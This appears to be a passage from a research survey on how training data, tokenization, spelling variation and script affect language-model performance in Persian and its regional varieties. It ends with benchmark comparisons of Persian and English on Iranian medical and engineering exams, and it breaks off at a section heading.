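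Few developers would train a model on scarce text alone. *Mix, Don't Tune* (Jeha, Sedova and colleagues, 2026) used about 1,000 training runs to measure how much a second language helps. The researchers took 200 million of the 55 billion Arabic tokens in FineWeb2 and trained models of 150 million to 1.43 billion parameters on either Arabic alone or both Arabic and English. They then tested the models on multiple-choice school science questions machine-translated into Arabic.

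Models trained only on Arabic scored only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. Their accuracy rose from 29.7% at the smallest model size to 31.1% at the largest, and careful tuning of the training settings raised the largest model's accuracy only to 32.3%. Adding English training data raised that model's accuracy 6.3 points above the untuned 31.1%. The best mix for the largest model, judged by its loss on new Arabic text, was only 10% Arabic.

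Jeha and colleagues also calculated how much extra Arabic text would have had the same effect as adding English. Measured by loss, it was two to three times the original amount of Arabic. Measured by accuracy on the science questions, it was two to thirteen times the original amount, and was highest for the largest models. English supplies facts that 200 million tokens of Arabic lack, but knowing those facts barely lowers the loss on Arabic web text.

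English text can teach a model some chemistry that it can then use in Tajik or Dari, but it is a poor source for the meaning of *pohantoon* or for how people in Shiraz shorten their verbs. A model could therefore improve on translated exam questions in a regional variety with little change in how well it handles local vocabulary.

Adding text from related languages gave a small gain. When Chang's team added 100 million tokens from ten similar languages to 1 million tokens of a scarce one, their largest models improved as much as if the scarce language had 33% more text. By comparison, the next step on their scale was ten times as much text. Adding ten dissimilar languages had the same effect as 22% more text. Similarity in syntax accounted for about 24% of the variation between languages, and adding geography and shared vocabulary to the analysis raised that to only 26%.

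Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained some models half on one language and half on another, then measured how many tokens each needed to match a model trained on the first language alone. They scored 80 pairs this way and estimated the rest of a 38-by-38 table. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in their main comparison. A shared script made more difference than a shared language family. Pairs with the same script scored −0.23 on average, and pairs with different scripts scored −0.39 (higher is better).

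Script matters for Tajik because its Cyrillic spelling shares almost no tokens with the Perso-Arabic one. A model reading Tajik may therefore draw less on its Iranian Persian text than the closeness of the two varieties would suggest. A shared script does not guarantee that languages help each other, since Urdu and Pashto, which use forms of the Perso-Arabic script, interfered with every other language in the table.

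Besides script and kinship, shared vocabulary can also matter, and it can help languages from different families. Cao's team trained two models of 684 million parameters on 100 billion tokens each, half of them Chinese. One model got 49.5% Spanish and 0.5% Japanese, and the other got the reverse. The model with more Japanese had a clearly lower loss on Chinese, probably because Japanese and Chinese share many words.

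Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of 1.1 billion parameters on ten languages that use Cyrillic, including Tajik, with English, Russian or both as helper languages. English and Russian were about equally useful when the helper made up no more than half of the text. Above that share, when little text remained for the ten languages, Russian was slightly better. Using both helpers gave the best results overall. These results are averages over all ten languages, and the experiment did not test Iranian Persian, Tajik's closest relative, as a helper.

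Help from other languages is also why developers usually adapt an existing multilingual model to Persian instead of training one from scratch. In experiments by Longpre and colleagues with 2-billion-parameter models, training from scratch outperformed adaptation only after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Matina, the largest Persian collection in the inventory, has 72.9 billion tokens.

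### Many languages in one model

Adding languages can also harm performance because they compete for the same parameters, an effect researchers call the *curse of multilinguality*. Chang and colleagues found that when a language already had a billion tokens of training text, adding a billion tokens of other languages hurt performance in that language as much as removing 63% of its text, or 88% in their smallest models. None of their models had more than 46 million parameters, far fewer than any current chatbot, so these percentages are not useful estimates for current systems. Adding languages could still harm larger models.

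Later experiments disagree about that. In Longpre's, loss rose as the number of languages grew, and a larger model reduced the penalty more than extra text did. They summarise the pattern in a formula:

$$L = L_\infty + A\,\frac{K^{0.11}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\,\frac{K^{-0.04}}{D^{\beta}}$$

*K* is the number of languages, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the language of interest. The first term is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, and the other letters are fitted constants. The positive exponent means that each added language takes up some of the model's capacity, and the negative one means that it also slightly reduces how much text every language needs. To quadruple the number of languages without losing quality, a developer would need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. Each language would then have 2.74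 / 4 = 0.685 times as much text as before, or about a third less.

Foroutan's team found no significant curse of multilinguality. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, keeping English at 40% and raising the number of other languages from 25 to 400. English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 other languages. But they sampled the other languages in proportion to the available text, so the smallest languages made up very little of the training data. Tajik has about 0.015% of the documents in FineWeb2. Adding hundreds of languages of that size barely changes the mix, so it would probably do little harm to the large ones.

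When Foroutan and colleagues sampled the small languages more heavily, English loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707, and loss in the other languages rose by up to about 0.1. They attribute this to the poorer quality of text in small languages. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, since Longpre's team gave every language an equal share. Together, they suggest that large languages lose little if small ones keep their tiny natural share of the training data. Giving the small ones more worsens performance in other languages, though a bigger model can largely offset this.

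The tokenizer, which must divide a fixed vocabulary among more and more languages, cannot fully explain the curse. *Pixel* models read text as images and have no tokenizer, but *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) reports that they also got worse as languages were added, although the amount of text per language stayed the same. A larger model recovered the loss. Tokenizers may still matter for other reasons.

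The harm can appear with very few languages if the model is small. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) tests programs that standardize non-standard spelling, a task that informal Persian also needs. With the total amount of training text held constant, the best number of languages for one model was about two on average, and by twelve the score had dropped by about 52%. Each language got less text as others were added, so the experiment cannot show how much of the drop came from having less text per language and how much from languages competing for the model's parameters.

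In theory, competition between languages need not be severe. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space a model uses to represent meanings needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages, so going from 100 languages to 200 would take no more extra space than going from 50 to 100. The same paper found the curse of multilinguality in trained models, so current training methods evidently fall short of what is possible.

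The *mixture of experts* design, which stores many alternative sub-networks and sends each token through only a few, reduces the harm from adding languages. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1, 4, 16 or 32 experts on up to 200 languages and compared them at equal amounts of text per language. For the 12 original languages, the penalty for expanding to 200 was 83% smaller with 32 experts than in an ordinary model.

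Even so, many of the original 12 languages did worse in a representative test after the average loss returned to its earlier level. This is the same problem as in the review-sorting example, now in a trained model. A developer who adds languages and reports that average quality held steady has not shown that Persian, or any other single language, was unharmed.

### Labelled examples and fine-tuning

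The experiments described so far concern raw text. To test the effect of labelled data, researchers can plot a *learning curve* by fine-tuning a model on, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples and scoring it at each size. If the curve is steep, more labels would help, but if it is flat, something else is limiting the model.

No published learning curve for a Persian classifier seems to compare regional varieties. Researchers could easily draw smaller samples from the labelled reviews in MirasOpinion to plot a curve for standard Persian. For Shirazi or Hazaragi, 100 sentences per variety would give them only the first point of the curve.

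The closest substitute is a study of machine translation. In *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages*, Kantharuban, Vulić and Korhonen (2023) fine-tuned two systems on Low German and on Vernacular Malay. The systems were a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB, Meta's model for 200 languages, and OpusMT, a smaller model from the University of Helsinki. The researchers tried thirty amounts of data, with three samples at each amount and three training runs on each sample, to limit the effect of chance.

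The curves differed widely. On Vernacular Malay, NLLB improved little as the data grew, while OpusMT improved steeply from the start. On Low German, OpusMT got better at translating into English but stayed poor in the other direction. In some cases a small amount of data closed the gap with the standard variety entirely, and in others the improvement was marginal. These curves therefore cannot be used to estimate how many Shirazi examples a Persian model would need, because that depends on the model, its earlier training and whether it has to read or write the variety.

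### Wealth, speakers and similarity

Experiments like these are expensive, so many researchers instead compare existing systems across languages and look for factors that correlate with good results. In *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021) found that the wealth of a language's speakers predicted the number of research papers on it clearly better than the number of speakers did. Paper counts reflect researchers' attention, and a language with many papers can still have weak models.

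The two factors are also closely related by construction. Blasi and colleagues assigned each language a share of national income equal to its speakers' share of the country's population. Nahuatl speakers, for instance, are about 1.3% of Mexico's population, so Nahuatl gets 1.3% of Mexico's GDP. A language's estimated wealth is therefore its number of speakers multiplied by the country's income per head. Within Iran, the method would assign the same income per head to speakers of every regional variety, whether they live in Tehran or in a poor rural province.

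The wealth and number of speakers explain performance much less well among varieties of one language. Kantharuban's team tested translation on 30 varieties of seven languages and speech recognition on 33 varieties of seven languages. They compared the results with these two factors and with *lexical similarity*, which measures how close a variety's vocabulary is to that of the best-scoring variety. In the table, a positive figure for translation means that a higher value of the factor went with better results. For speech recognition, a negative figure means this, because the scores are error rates.

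| Factor | Translation into the variety | Translation into English | Speech errors, multilingual systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| National income | 0.11 | 0.16 | −0.25 |
| Income per head | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Number of speakers | 0.04 | −0.13 | −0.30 |
| Human Development Index | −0.06 | −0.03 | 0.23 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.48 | 0.69 | −0.70 |

Lexical similarity was the only factor with a strong and consistent link to performance. Higher income per head was even associated with more speech recognition errors. Income figures exist only for whole countries, so the wealth analysis leaves out minority varieties within a country, such as Vernacular Malay.

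Training data matters as well as similarity to the standard. A variety close to the standard does well because the model has trained on a lot of text in the standard, which also serves as data for the variety. Kantharuban and colleagues did not know how much text in each variety the systems had trained on, so they could not use their correlations to compare the effects of data and similarity. They noticed that better systems often had larger gaps between varieties. Mandarin varieties scored about the same as each other on NLLB and OpusMT but differed significantly on Google's system, which was better at Mandarin overall. If most of the added training text is in the standard, the standard is likely to gain most from it.

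Comparing Iranian Persian with Tajik has the same problem because the two differ in wealth, number of speakers, script and amount of text. Researchers could isolate the effect of the amount of text by training one model on the available Tajik text and another on an equal amount of Iranian Persian text. If the Persian model did as badly as the Tajik one on parallel tests, scarcity would be enough to explain the gap. If it did much better, the cause would have to be something else, such as the script or the quality of the Tajik text.

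## Experiments on spelling, script and tokenization

Many Persian words have more than one spelling, and a tokenizer turns each spelling into a different sequence of tokens. A count of documents therefore overstates how much a model can learn from them. In the verb *mi-ravam* ("I go"), for example, careful writers put a *zero-width non-joiner*, or half-space, between the prefix *mi-* and the rest. This character stops the letters on either side from joining but leaves no visible gap. Other writers type an ordinary space or run the two parts together.

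People often leave out the half-space in informal writing, according to *Automatic Real-word Error Correction in Persian Text* (Dashti, Khatibi Bardsiri and Jafari Shahbazzadeh, 2024). *H-Net++* (2025), which presents a tokenizer-free language model, found half-spaces in 89.2% of 2.32 million Persian documents. Compound words accounted for 45.2% of the half-spaces and verb forms such as *mi-ravam* for 28.7%. The collection favours formal text, so the half-space is probably rarer in Persian writing as a whole.

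### One verb in several spellings

Most tokenizers learn their vocabulary by *byte-pair encoding*. The method starts from single bytes, the units in which computers store text, and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Common words end up as one token, while rare words stay in pieces.

Persian spells *mi-ravam* with five letters (*m, y, r, v, m*) and leaves out both short *a* sounds. Each letter takes two bytes, a half-space takes three, and an ordinary space takes one. The token splits in the table are illustrations, since every tokenizer has its own vocabulary.

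| What the writer types | Bytes | Possible tokens |
|---|---|---|
| *mi* + half-space + *ravam* | 13 | *mi*, half-space, *ravam* |
| *mi* + space + *ravam* | 11 | *mi*, space-*ravam* |
| *miravam* | 10 | *mir*, *vam* |

Many tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so they treat the *ravam* in the first two forms as two unrelated tokens, *ravam* and space-*ravam*. The joined form might begin with the token *mir*, which is a title and part of many names and is unrelated to the verb "to go". Most tokenizers also split text at spaces before they learn merges, so the spaced form can never become a single token, however common it is.

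Two letters create even more forms. *Kaf* (k) and *yeh* (y or i) each have one character code for Arabic and another for Persian. The Persian word *kif* ("bag") contains both letters, in positions where the two versions look the same, so it can be encoded as four different strings that look identical on screen. The string with both Arabic codes is also the Arabic word *kayf* ("how"), which a multilingual tokenizer may well have as a single token. *Mi-ravam* also contains a *yeh*, so its three spellings become six.

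The invented review-sorting program from the last section, whose error was 0.10 + 2/√*n* for *n* labelled examples, shows why this hurts a rare variety most. If reviewers follow *k* equally common spelling habits, and the program learns nothing about one habit from the others, each habit has only *n*/*k* examples:

$$\text{error} = 0.10 + \frac{2\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With three spelling habits, the error rises from 12% to 13.5% for standard Persian with 10,000 examples, and from 30% to 45% for a regional variety with 100 examples. These increases are the worst case, because real models connect different spellings of a word when each is common enough.

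Persian spelling also creates the opposite problem, in which one written form stands for several words. The letters *k-r-m* can spell *kerm* ("worm"), *kerem* ("cream") or *karam* ("generosity"). Writing also omits the *ezafe*, a short *-e* that links a noun to its owner or description. *Pedar-e Ali āmad* ("Ali's father came") and *pedar, Ali āmad* ("Father, Ali came") look identical without the comma. A model has to infer the right reading from context, and a variety with little text gives it fewer examples to learn from. Writers can mark the short vowels, but this gives the tokenizer another spelling of the same word to split.

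Many people type Persian in Latin letters, with no agreed spelling. *Kheyli* ("very") also appears as *kheili* and *xeyli*. The Tajik for "I go", *меравам*, is written in Cyrillic and shares no byte sequence with any of the Perso-Arabic forms.

### Respelling the same questions

To isolate the tokenizer's effect, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, trained 14 models that differed only in their tokenizers, which came from existing systems such as GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3. Each model had about a billion parameters, and all had the same design, the same starting values and the same mix of training text, 40% English and 15% each of Persian, Chinese, Turkish and Italian.

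Native speakers translated 40 easy multiple-choice questions, such as naming the capital of France, and altered them in ways that real users might. The researchers reported each drop in accuracy as a share of the original level. The 14 models averaged 78% on the unaltered Persian questions, so a drop of 43% would leave them at about 44%. Guessing among four options gives 25%.

| Change to the Persian question | Average drop | Smallest drop (tokenizer) | Largest drop (tokenizer) |
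|---|---|---|---|
| Latin letters | 55% | 40% (Gemma 2) | 68% (Qwen 3) |
| Arabic keyboard | 43% | 25% (TokenMonster) | 55% (Aya) |
| Added short-vowel marks | 41% | 21% (TokenMonster) | 60% (Llama 3.2) |
| Regional wording | 30% | 22% (TokenMonster) | 37% (Tekken) |
| Slips to a neighbouring key | 26% | 16% (GPT-2) | 42% (Aya) |
| Zero-width characters | 24% | 9% (mBERT) | 38% (Qwen 3) |
| Colloquial wording | 15% | 0% (TokenMonster) | 32% (Qwen 3) |

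The Arabic-keyboard test comes closest to the *kaf* and *yeh* problem, but it probably overstates the problem because an Arabic keyboard also lacks the four letters that Persian added to the alphabet (*p*, *ch*, *zh* and *g*), so some words change visibly. The zero-width test inserted invisible characters into the questions, which is not quite the same as choosing among the usual spellings of *mi-ravam*. Similar characters had almost no effect on Chinese, where the average drop was −1%. Altıntaş and colleagues attribute the difference to Persian's reliance on both spaces and joined letters to show where words begin and end. The tokenizer from mBERT, an older multilingual model, did best on this test, and it removes or standardises such characters before splitting the text.

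The regional row mixes Persian varieties with Mazandarani, a separate language, so its 30% average may overstate the effect of regional Persian. The accent list of Sameti and colleagues also mixes Persian varieties with a separate language.

Removing the tokenizer's vocabulary did not solve the problem. One of the 14 models read raw bytes, as Google's ByT5 does. Its performance dropped 61% on Latin letters, 42% on vowel marks and 32% on zero-width characters, all slightly worse than average. Reading bytes avoids splitting words in odd places, but the model still has to learn that two byte sequences mean the same thing.

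TokenMonster, whose vocabulary of 32,000 tokens comes entirely from English text, had the smallest drop in four of the seven tests. Altıntaş and colleagues attribute this to its consistency, since it limits how many token sequences can represent the same word. But it also had the lowest accuracy on the unaltered Persian questions (70%), so it had fewer correct answers to lose. With only 40 questions, the margin of error on each model's Persian score is about 13 points, so the averages are more reliable than the ranking of tokenizers.

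Larger models are less affected, though how much less is open to interpretation. Altıntaş and colleagues trained models with Llama 3.2's tokenizer at 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and performance fell by an average of 26%, 26% and 22% across all languages and changes. The researchers conclude that the tokenizer matters more than scale. But their small model with Qwen 3's tokenizer also had an average drop of 26%, while Qwen3-8B, a commercial model with far more training, had an average drop of 11%. They call the gains in such models modest, yet this drop is less than half as large. Qwen3-8B differs from the small model in size, data and training time, so the comparison cannot show which of these reduced the drop.

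British and American English allow a cleaner test of how models handle a minority spelling, because only the spelling differs. Nielsen, Kirov and Roark (2023), in *Spelling convention sensitivity in neural language models*, examined the 770-million-parameter version of T5, a Google model from 2019. When a passage of its training text contained two words that have both British and American spellings, both were American 75% of the time and both British 15%. After an American spelling, T5 gave a second American spelling a probability of 0.86. After a British spelling, it gave a second British spelling a probability of only 0.61, or 0.52 if ten neutral words came in between. In the training text, British spellings followed British ones 73% of the time, so T5 kept to British spelling less consistently than the text it learned from.

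A model could similarly switch from a Persian writer's spelling to the more common one. No equivalent test for Persian seems to exist, and today's models may well do better than T5.

### Normalising the script

The obvious remedy is *normalisation*, which rewrites text into one standard spelling before a model reads it. In *Graphemic Normalization of the Perso-Arabic Script*, Doctor, Gutkin and colleagues (2022) show six ways to encode the Arabic word for "leader", four of which look identical. The normalisation procedure in Unicode, the international standard for character codes, merges only two of those four, so the researchers wrote extra rules for each language. Their rules for Persian, Urdu and Central Kurdish replace the Arabic *yeh* with the Persian one, while those for Uyghur, Sindhi and Malay do the reverse. Applying the Persian rules to a mixed-language web collection would therefore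 damage the Uyghur text in it.

They first tested normalisation on simple language models, which predict each word from the one to four words before it. They trained these on Wikipedia text in eight languages and repeated the experiment with 100 random splits of the data. They kept every sentence that normalisation would change in the training data, so both versions of each model were tested on the same sentences. The models trained on normalised text had a lower average loss in seven of the eight languages. Loss fell by about 3% in Malay, by a little over 1% in Sindhi and by half a percent or less in the other five. Kashmiri, which had the least text, showed no reliable change.

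The software has rules for Persian and Dari, but the experiments did not include either. Urdu, which also uses the Persian forms of *kaf* and *yeh*, is probably the best guide to how they would fare. Normalisation changed only 0.18% of the lines in Urdu Wikipedia, and loss fell by about 0.1%. Normalising a Persian encyclopaedia would probably help as little, since its editors already tidy the text. Chat messages would have more to correct, but Doctor and colleagues' rules concern letters and marks, so *mi-ravam* with an ordinary space would remain a separate form.

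For translation from each of four languages into English, they trained one model on the original text and another on the normalised text. They also trained a pair of models on all four languages combined.

| Language | BLEU, separate models (original → normalised) | BLEU, pooled models (original → normalised) |
|---|---|---|
| Kurdish | 10.7 → 15.6 | 13.0 → 18.5 |
| Sindhi | 15.4 → 15.6 | 14.6 → 15.7 |
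| Urdu | 13.4 → 13.9 | 11.2 → 12.3 |
| Uyghur | 10.0 → 10.0 | 15.3 → 17.0 |

The pooled models improved significantly in every language. Of the separate models, only the Kurdish one had a large gain, which is puzzling because just 329 of the 2,000 Kurdish test sentences were in Perso-Arabic script. The other five sixths had few or no letters to normalise. Part of the gain may come from chance differences between two training runs, which the significance tests do not measure.

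The design of these models also increased the benefit of normalisation. Their vocabularies held only the 50,000 most frequent words in each language, so an unusual spelling could be left out. A modern tokenizer would split that spelling into pieces and keep some of the information. The benefit for a current Persian model is therefore likely to be smaller, but nobody seems to have tested this directly by training the same model on normalised and unnormalised Persian and publishing the results.

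Normalisation also can't fix a typing slip that produces another real word. Such slips make up 25% to 40% of spelling errors in English, according to research that Dashti and colleagues cite. Their program, which uses context to find and correct these errors in Persian, had an F1 score of 96.6% for detection and corrected 99.1%. Persian has few collections of such errors, so researchers often insert artificial ones into clean text. These artificial errors may be easier to correct than people's actual mistakes.

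### What Persian costs in tokens

*Tokenization parity* compares the number of tokens that a tokenizer needs for the same content in two languages. Kanjirangat, Samardžić and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization and Representation Biases in Multilingual Models on Dialectal NLP Tasks*, use English as the reference:

$$\text{TP} = \frac{\text{tokens in the sentence}}{\text{tokens in its English translation}}$$

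A value of 1 means that the language needs as many tokens as English, and a higher value means that it needs more. Altıntaş and colleagues calculated the same ratio for their 14 tokenizers, using parallel sentences in five languages. The table gives seven of the results for Persian.

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Tokens per Persian word | TP, Persian to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 4.91 | 5.35 |
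| Phi-3 | 32,064 | 4.77 | 4.08 |
| Qwen 3 | 151,646 | 2.45 | 2.63 |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 1.93 | 1.55 |
| Llama 3.2 | 128,256 | 1.94 | 1.52 |
| Gemma 2 | 256,128 | 1.83 | 1.45 |
| XGLM | 256,008 | 1.36 | 1.21 |

Text that takes 1,000 tokens in English needs roughly 5,350 in Persian with GPT-2's tokenizer from 2019, but only about 1,550 with GPT-4o's from 2024. This matters to users because companies usually charge by the token and a model can read only a limited number at once. Ahia and colleagues raised the cost issue in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023). *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, by Petrov and colleagues (2023), called the ratio of a language's token count to that of English its *premium*. Persian's premium has since shrunk a good deal, though it is still high with Qwen 3's recent tokenizer. No comparable figures seem to exist for the leading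 models of late 2026, and this comparison did not include Tajik.

When the number of training tokens is fixed, a high token count per word also reduces the already limited text a model learns from. Altıntaş and colleagues trained each model on 15 billion Persian tokens. That is about 3 billion words with GPT-2's tokenizer, which uses 4.91 tokens per word, and about 8 billion with Gemma 2's, which uses 1.83.

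A tokenizer that produces fewer tokens does not necessarily split words in better places. *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages* (2025) measured how often tokenizers split words at the boundaries between their meaningful parts, such as *ketāb* ("book") and the plural ending *-hā*. For Persian, Llama 2's tokenizer found all of these boundaries, XGLM's 79%, BLOOM's 68%, Gemma 3's 58% and Llama 3's 55%. Llama 2's perfect score is misleading, because a tokenizer that cuts Persian into single letters cannot miss a boundary. The low scores of Gemma 3 and Llama 3 are also hard to interpret, because a tokenizer that keeps *ketābhā* ("books") as a single token misses the boundary, but the model may still have learned the word well.

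### Tokenizers or data

Tokenization parity describes only length. Kanjirangat and colleagues also used *information parity*, which compares how well a model predicts the same text in two languages:

$$\text{IP} = \frac{-\ln P(\text{English text})}{-\ln P(\text{the same text in the other language})}$$

*P* is the probability that the model gives to the whole text, so the numerator and denominator are each the sum of the token losses described in the last section. If a model has a total loss of 45 on an English sentence and 60 on its Persian translation, IP is 0.75. A value closer to 1 would mean that the model handles Persian almost as well as English. Because IP adds up the losses instead of averaging them per token, it depends less than TP on how finely the tokenizer splits the text.

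Kanjirangat and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT, Phi-3.5-mini and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on three tasks and checked whether languages with better parity had better scores. They could calculate IP only for Phi-3.5-mini and Llama 3.2, because mBERT does not predict text from left to right.

| Task | Languages and varieties | Link with TP | Link with IP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the dialect | Varieties of Arabic, Swiss German, French and Spanish, and five Indo-Aryan languages | More tokens went with better scores in mBERT and Phi-3.5, worse in Llama 3.2 | Higher IP went with worse scores in Phi-3.5, better in Llama 3.2 |
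| Identifying the topic | 29 | Moderate: more tokens, worse scores | Stronger than TP, especially in Phi-3.5: higher IP, better scores |
| Finding the answer in a passage | 24 | Strong in mBERT and Phi-3.5, moderate in Llama 3.2: more tokens, worse scores | Moderate in Phi-3.5, negligible in Llama 3.2 |

The results fit what each task requires. To find an answer, a model must mark exactly where it begins and ends, which is harder when words are split into fragments, whereas identifying a topic takes only the general meaning. Dialects often differ in small details of spelling and endings, which a tokenizer that cuts words finely may expose. A model could therefore recognise a text as Shirazi because of this splitting and still fail to understand it. The dialect result is the weakest of the three because it rests on only five datasets, none of them Persian.

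Kanjirangat and colleagues also print Llama 3.2's tokens for an Arabic sentence, which appear as accented Latin letters, and suggest that the tokenizer treats Arabic as Latin text. This is probably a misunderstanding, because tokenizers of this type display each byte as a stand-in character, and the model receives only token numbers. The disadvantage for Arabic is the number of tokens needed to represent its text.

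Other experiments support the view that tokenizers cause part of the gap. Altıntaş and colleagues cite Rust and colleagues (2021), who found that a tokenizer made for one language mattered as much as the amount of pretraining text. They also cite Ali and colleagues (2024), who found that English-centred tokenizers severely reduced performance in five European languages.

Kanjirangat found that whether a language had much or little text available affected scores more than whether it used the Latin script, especially in Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.2. IP also varied with the amount of text available, so its link with good scores may partly reflect the amount of training data.

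Altıntaş and colleagues tested the two explanations more directly by retraining four of their models on identical text instead of equal numbers of tokens. The model with the tokenizer from Comma, an open model, was trained on 70% more tokens than before. Its average drop on altered questions barely changed, from 22% to 24%, so its trouble with respelled text did not come from too little training. The experiment gives less evidence about ordinary Persian. The models with GPT-2's and GPT-4o's tokenizers scored 78% and 75% on the unaltered Persian questions, although they need very different numbers of tokens for the same text, but the researchers had chosen questions that most of the models could answer. On a harder reading test that included Persian, the models scored only slightly above guessing, too low to reveal any effect of the tokenizer.

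Scarce data also leads to poor tokenization, because byte-pair encoding builds tokens from frequent sequences. A variety with little text gets few tokens of its own, and its words stay split into pieces. Developers can reduce this problem by choosing what text the tokenizer learns from. *Persian-Phi* (2025), which adapts Microsoft's small Phi-3 model to Persian, found that the original tokenizer lacked tokens for Persian prefixes, suffixes and compounds. Its developers trained a new vocabulary of 5,000 tokens on Persian Wikipedia and added it to the old one. They normalised the text first, so the new tokens suit formal Persian, and colloquial forms such as *migam* ("I say") and *Tehrun* probably still break into pieces.

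## Benchmark comparisons of Persian with English

The performance gap between Persian and English depends mainly on the model. In 2025, the best commercial systems answered Iranian medical exam questions slightly better in Persian than in English translation, while some small open models did little better than guessing in Persian. A single average doesn't show this range, and the most specific average in print has no published calculation to support it.

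### The same medical questions in both languages

*PersianMedQA* (Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest parallel test. It contains 20,785 multiple-choice questions from 14 years of Iran's national exams for doctors, covering 23 specialties and excluding questions that needed an image. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash translated the questions into English, and a physician checked the medical terms and meaning in the translations.

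The researchers then tested 41 models on both versions of 5,236 of the questions. They gave the instructions in English both times, because most models followed English instructions better. The test therefore measures how well models answer Persian questions but not how well they follow Persian instructions. Each question has four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right.

| Model | Persian | English | Difference (points) |
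|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83.1% | 80.7% | +2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (preview) | 82.4% | 79.1% | +3.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.2% | 77.4% | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 67.0% | 73.5% | −6.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 65.2% | 70.3% | −5.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 51.3% | 64.6% | −13.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40.0% | 58.3% | −18.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | 41.5% | −10.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.7% | 47.4% | −18.7 |

Only five of the 41 models did better in Persian than in English, and two of those scored close to chance in both languages. The other three were GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models.

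The differences in points understate how much weak models lose in Persian, because guessing alone scores about 25%. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 16.5 points above guessing in English, and it lost 10.6 of those points, or 64%, in Persian. Qwen 2.5 7B lost 55% of its margin over guessing and Mistral 7B lost 83%, but Llama 3.1 405B lost only 13%.

GPT-4.1's advantage in Persian is too large to be chance, since the margin of error on a paired difference is only about 1 point with this many questions. But GPT-4.1 may not be better at Persian than at English, because the English questions are machine translations, and any error or lost nuance in translation lowers the English score.

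Memorisation is another possible explanation. The exam papers have circulated in commercial study materials for over a decade, so pretraining data may include some of the Persian questions, but not the new English versions. The researchers searched the web for fewer than 50 of the questions and found few exact matches. Accuracy also did not drop on the 2023 and 2024 exams, which postdate most of the models' training data. Large-scale memorisation is therefore unlikely, though a small amount could still account for 2 points.

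If translation lowered every model's English score by as much as it may have lowered GPT-4.1's, the true gap for Llama 3.1 405B would be closer to 9 points than 6.5. A bad translation usually lowers scores in the language it produces, so tests translated from English into Persian tend to exaggerate how far Persian lags.

### Questions answered correctly in only one language

Depending on the model, 3% to 10% of the medical questions were answered correctly in Persian but not in English. One was about a 13-year-old with a dog bite who needed tetanus protection. Asked in Persian, the model chose both the vaccine and tetanus antibodies, which is correct under Iranian guidelines. Asked in English, it chose the vaccine alone. Iranian children usually have their last routine dose at six, so this patient was seven years past it. Iranian guidelines call for both treatments more than five years after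 the last dose, while Western ones often call for the vaccine alone up to ten years.

The English version of the question is an accurate translation but does not mention Iran, so the model lacked its main clue about which guidelines to apply. Adding "in Iran" might have been enough to get the right answer. A physician who reviewed GPT-4.1's step-by-step reasoning found the same kind of mistake elsewhere. For a patient with a weak immune system and a suspected fungal sinus infection, GPT-4.1 recommended an MRI scan before a biopsy, although Iranian practice is to do the biopsy urgently.

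Most models answered more questions correctly only in English than only in Persian. The difference between these two shares equals the overall accuracy gap, which was 18.3 points for Qwen 2.5 7B. If that model answered between 3% and 10% of questions correctly only in Persian, it answered between about 21% and 28% correctly only in English. Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues attribute the answers that were correct only in English to the models' greater exposure to English medical text, especially its specialised terms.

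They also conclude that the 3–10% of questions answered correctly only in Persian require knowledge specific to Iran. That is probably too strong, because a test with almost no local content produced similar figures. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams*, used 433 questions in electrical and computer engineering from the 2024 and 2025 exams. One bilingual engineer translated them into English and another checked the translations. In October 2025 they tested four leading models on both versions.

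| Model | English | Persian | Right only in English | Right only in Persian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.6% | 79.2% | 7.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5% | 78.3% | 6.9% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4 | 73.0% | 70.4% | 11.1% | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.1% | 71.4% | 8.5% | 8.8% |

Circuit theory does not vary by country, yet 6.5% to 8.8% of the answers were right only in Persian. A model can change its answer when the wording changes slightly or when it is asked the same question again. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad ran each test once, so they could not separate the effect of wording from variation between runs. The tetanus question is a convincing case of local knowledge, but such cases may make up far less than 3–10% of the medical exam.

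Comparing several models can also reveal a bad translation. If the English version of a question had a different meaning, most models should get it right in the same language and wrong in the other. Only 5 of the 433 engineering questions showed this pattern in at least three of the four models. The same check on the 41 models in the medical test would help find errors in its machine translation.

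### The 18.7% figure

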